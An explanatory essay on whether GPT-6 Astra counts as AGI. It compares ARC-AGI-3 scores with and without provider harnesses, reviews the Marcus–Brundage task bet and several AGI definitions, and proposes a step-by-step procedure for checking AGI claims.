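ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare different companies' models on equal terms, and thinks a future AGI should be able to pass with it. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the human players could remember their own reasoning. A harness that contains strategies for a particular game would be less fair. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness but 0% on an unfamiliar one. The adapter contains no such strategies, since it uses general features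 that OpenAI offers to any developer.

Mixing the two figures produces misleading comparisons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, highlighted 99.9%, and many news stories compared that with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, even though only Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects this mistake in TNW's own coverage and gives the proper comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still an enormous improvement. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the effect of retained reasoning and condensed conversations in July, so some of the apparent jump came from features OpenAI already had.

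Even the higher score doesn't prove that Astra is AGI. ARC Prize said when it launched the benchmark that a near-perfect score would not be proof, and it repeated this after testing Astra. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, so scores on them are little evidence of how well Astra would learn to nurse patients or run a negotiation.

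Newer models have since matched or passed Astra. The standard scores for the later models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, the foundation's results summary, released on 4 December. The scores in the other column are from ARC Prize's *Results* and appear to come from provider adapters.

| Model | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.95% |
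| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.46% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

Changing the harness reverses the ranking of the two November models. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, reached 99.09% in November. If a score above 97% were enough for AGI, three companies would have had it by mid-November. The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

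### The Marcus–Brundage tasks

The AGI Society also includes a list of ten tasks from a bet that Marcus made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. Marcus and Brundage agree that this would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. They sort the tasks into three levels of difficulty:

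- **Ordinary adults:** follow the plot of a new film, answer questions about a new novel, write accurate biographies and obituaries, and learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours.
- **Experts:** write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code.
- **The most proficient people:** write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays, make Nobel-calibre discoveries, and convert published proofs into a form that a computer can check.

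Ten entirely separate systems, one for each task, wouldn't count as AGI. Developers may adapt a system to each task at modest cost. Marcus and Brundage suggest allowing a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work.

To reach eight, an AI has to do at least two of the last four tasks, which hardly any individual could do. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. This is a good reason not to treat the list as a minimum requirement. But Marcus and Brundage claim only that success would be strong evidence of generality, so a system that managed six tasks could still count as AGI by another definition.

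After Astra's launch, Marcus wrote that no AI had succeeded at any of the ten as far as he knew, in a passage quoted in the Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI*. There is now relevant evidence for at least three of them:

- **Video games:** the ARC-AGI-3 results come close, although commercial games are much more complicated.
- **Checking proofs:** OpenAI used Astra to formalise and check a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The bet suggests testing an AI on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and requiring it to succeed on all of them.
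- **Discoveries:** Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Claude. That is a discovery of the highest rank, but the task allows little or no human involvement.

A panel that Marcus and Brundage both accept will decide whether AI has succeeded.

### Six definitions applied to GPT-6 Astra

The table applies four definitions and two tests to Astra as OpenAI released it in September 2026.

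| Definition or test | Verdict | Evidence | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter: outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Not shown | 72.6% on using a computer, 41.4% on AutomationBench | Results across many occupations, including manual ones if they count |
| *Levels of AGI*, Competent: at least the median of skilled adults on most non-physical tasks | Undecided | 97.6% on very hard mathematics | Comparisons with skilled adults on a broad, fixed list of tasks |
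| Ten-domain score of 100% | Probably not met | GPT-5 scored 57%, with zero for storing new memories | A score for Astra |
| Learning efficiency: acquires any human skill as efficiently as a person | Met on the ARC-AGI-3 games, undecided elsewhere | Fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels | Tests of learning real jobs, and a record of earlier practice |
| Text Turing test | Short version probably met | GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 passed | A trial with Astra, preferably a long one with hostile judges |
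| Coffee test | Not shown | No trial in an unfamiliar home | Trials with a robot in many homes |

OpenAI could have supplied some of the missing evidence for the first row by reporting Astra's score on GDPval, its test of valuable tasks from 44 occupations. Astra's launch announcement gave no GDPval score (EconoTimes, 2026). The test leaves out most manual work, so even a high score would be incomplete evidence.

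The verdicts on the ten-domain score and the Turing test are qualified with "probably" because the results come from older models. Forrester reports that Astra lost what it had learned during a run of ARC-AGI-3 when the run ended. This suggests that storing new memories is still a weakness, which is another reason to doubt that Astra would score 100% across the ten domains.

The system is the same in every row, so the verdicts differ because the definitions do, mainly in their task sets. Astra does best when the tasks are all of one kind and can be done on a screen, as with the games. Most of the evidence for wider task sets doesn't exist yet. Whom Astra is compared with matters less here. Comparing it with typical adults instead of skilled ones would make the *Levels of AGI* standard easier to meet, but it wouldn't show that Astra could cook. The harness changes the ARC-AGI-3 score by 37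 points but doesn't change the other five verdicts.

A failure to show that Astra is AGI under the charter's wording does not prove that it isn't. Someone who claims it isn't also needs evidence, such as a large body of valuable work that Astra does worse than people. Todd argued that the models of early 2026 fell short in this way because an employer would still have preferred a person for most jobs, but that argument would have to be made again for Astra.

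Forrester used a different method to conclude that Astra qualifies as AGI. It judged Astra against a definition it had published a year earlier, in August 2025, which was good practice. That definition describes AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating, and building its own tools. Forrester considers Astra barely over the threshold on learning and tool-building, and weakest on collaboration. But Forrester's first stage of AGI only has to be effective "within a specific domain under close supervision", so the label doesn't establish much generality.

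### How to check a claim

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* proposes a framework for judging claims about AGI. It sorts definitions into families by what they count as an achievement: performing tasks, replacing paid labour, reaching a level on a scale of capabilities, matching a profile of human mental abilities, or learning efficiently. A sixth position rejects yes-or-no verdicts. The framework then uses five criteria to rate how well each definition can settle public claims, and examines who controls that definition.

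The framework was tested on the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. With evidence from 2024 and 2025, only the task-performance family of definitions supported the claim. The scale, mental-profile and learning families didn't, and there wasn't enough evidence to decide under the labour family. The learning verdict is the most out of date, because it relied on a best competition score of 24% on Chollet's puzzles, whereas GPT-6 scores 95% on ARC-AGI-2. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the framework is more useful as a list of questions than as a source of verdicts.

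Combined with the problems in the Astra case, it suggests the following procedure:

1. **Find the original words and any definition that came with them.** If there is none, apply several definitions from different families, all published before the system came out. Choosing a definition after seeing the results lets people pick the answer. Forrester accuses Marcus of moving from the ten-domain definition, which he helped write, to his list of ten tasks. The list is the older of the two, so he didn't invent it to exclude Astra, but a change of task set still changes the question.
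2. **Fill in what the definition leaves out**, such as the comparator, the time limit and the tools allowed. Fix the pass mark too, before anyone looks at the scores.
3. **Identify one system.** Record the model's version, settings and harness, and don't pool results from several models. Astra checked OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, but a stronger internal model produced it, so the proof isn't evidence that Astra could have done so. Pooling can make AI look much broader than any one system. If three models each pass 70 of 100 tasks and their failures are unrelated, at least one of them will pass about 97 of the tasks, but none of the three can do more than 70.
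4. **Compare results from the same set-up, and save a dated copy.** TNW reports that OpenAI changed five figures in its launch announcement after publication. Astra's rate of invented answers went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Such changes may be honest corrections, but readers can't tell unless the company explains them.
5. **Match each result to the tasks in the definition and leave gaps blank.** A near-perfect score on one test shouldn't fill a gap somewhere else, and a gap isn't a failure.
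6. **Find out who controls the test.** The framework asks who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can verify it, and who may revise the threshold.
7. **Give a separate, dated verdict for each definition.** "Not shown under the charter in September 2026" is something that later evidence can correct.

Every approach has weaknesses in who controls the definition and the judging. OpenAI wrote the charter's definition and sells the system being judged, and the charter doesn't specify who certifies success. ARC Prize is more independent of the companies and has published its testing code, but it writes its own definition, runs the test and decides when to replace it. Its definition also has no pass mark, so progress on its benchmarks can never prove that a model is AGI. The Marcus–Brundage bet handles control better because a sceptic and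 an optimist agreed on the tasks in advance, and a panel acceptable to both will judge them.

### Whether a vague threshold matters

AGI was never a precise term, so all this checking may seem excessive. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has compared the path to AGI to a road trip to argue that vagueness near the threshold is expected and harmless. Someone driving from Seattle to Chicago, for example, can choose the right road without knowing exactly where Chicago begins, and an argument in the suburbs about whether the car has arrived is a sign that it is close. On this view, the disputes of September 2026 were to be expected as AI approached the human range, and settling them would change little.

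This view is right about many uses of the term. A laboratory deciding what to research next, or a hospital deciding whether to buy an AI assistant, can ask about particular abilities. Musser similarly notes that AI met some older definitions of AGI years ago but still lacks abilities that other definitions require, so any precise line would be arbitrary.

The comparison to Chicago's suburbs works less well when the definitions are far apart. The suburbs are next to each other, but AI may meet the standards in the table years apart, as Toner's point about uneven abilities suggests. A person who hears that AGI has arrived may therefore think machines can do every job when AI has only met a weaker standard. Todd adds that if companies announce AGI while daily life looks much the same, people may conclude that AGI was never important and ignore warnings about more capable systems.

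A vague definition of AGI also does harm when something depends on the date AGI is reached. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once gave the term a contractual meaning, and a law could use it to trigger new duties. Anyone bound by such a contract or law would need to know exactly which test counts and who decides whether a system has passed it.
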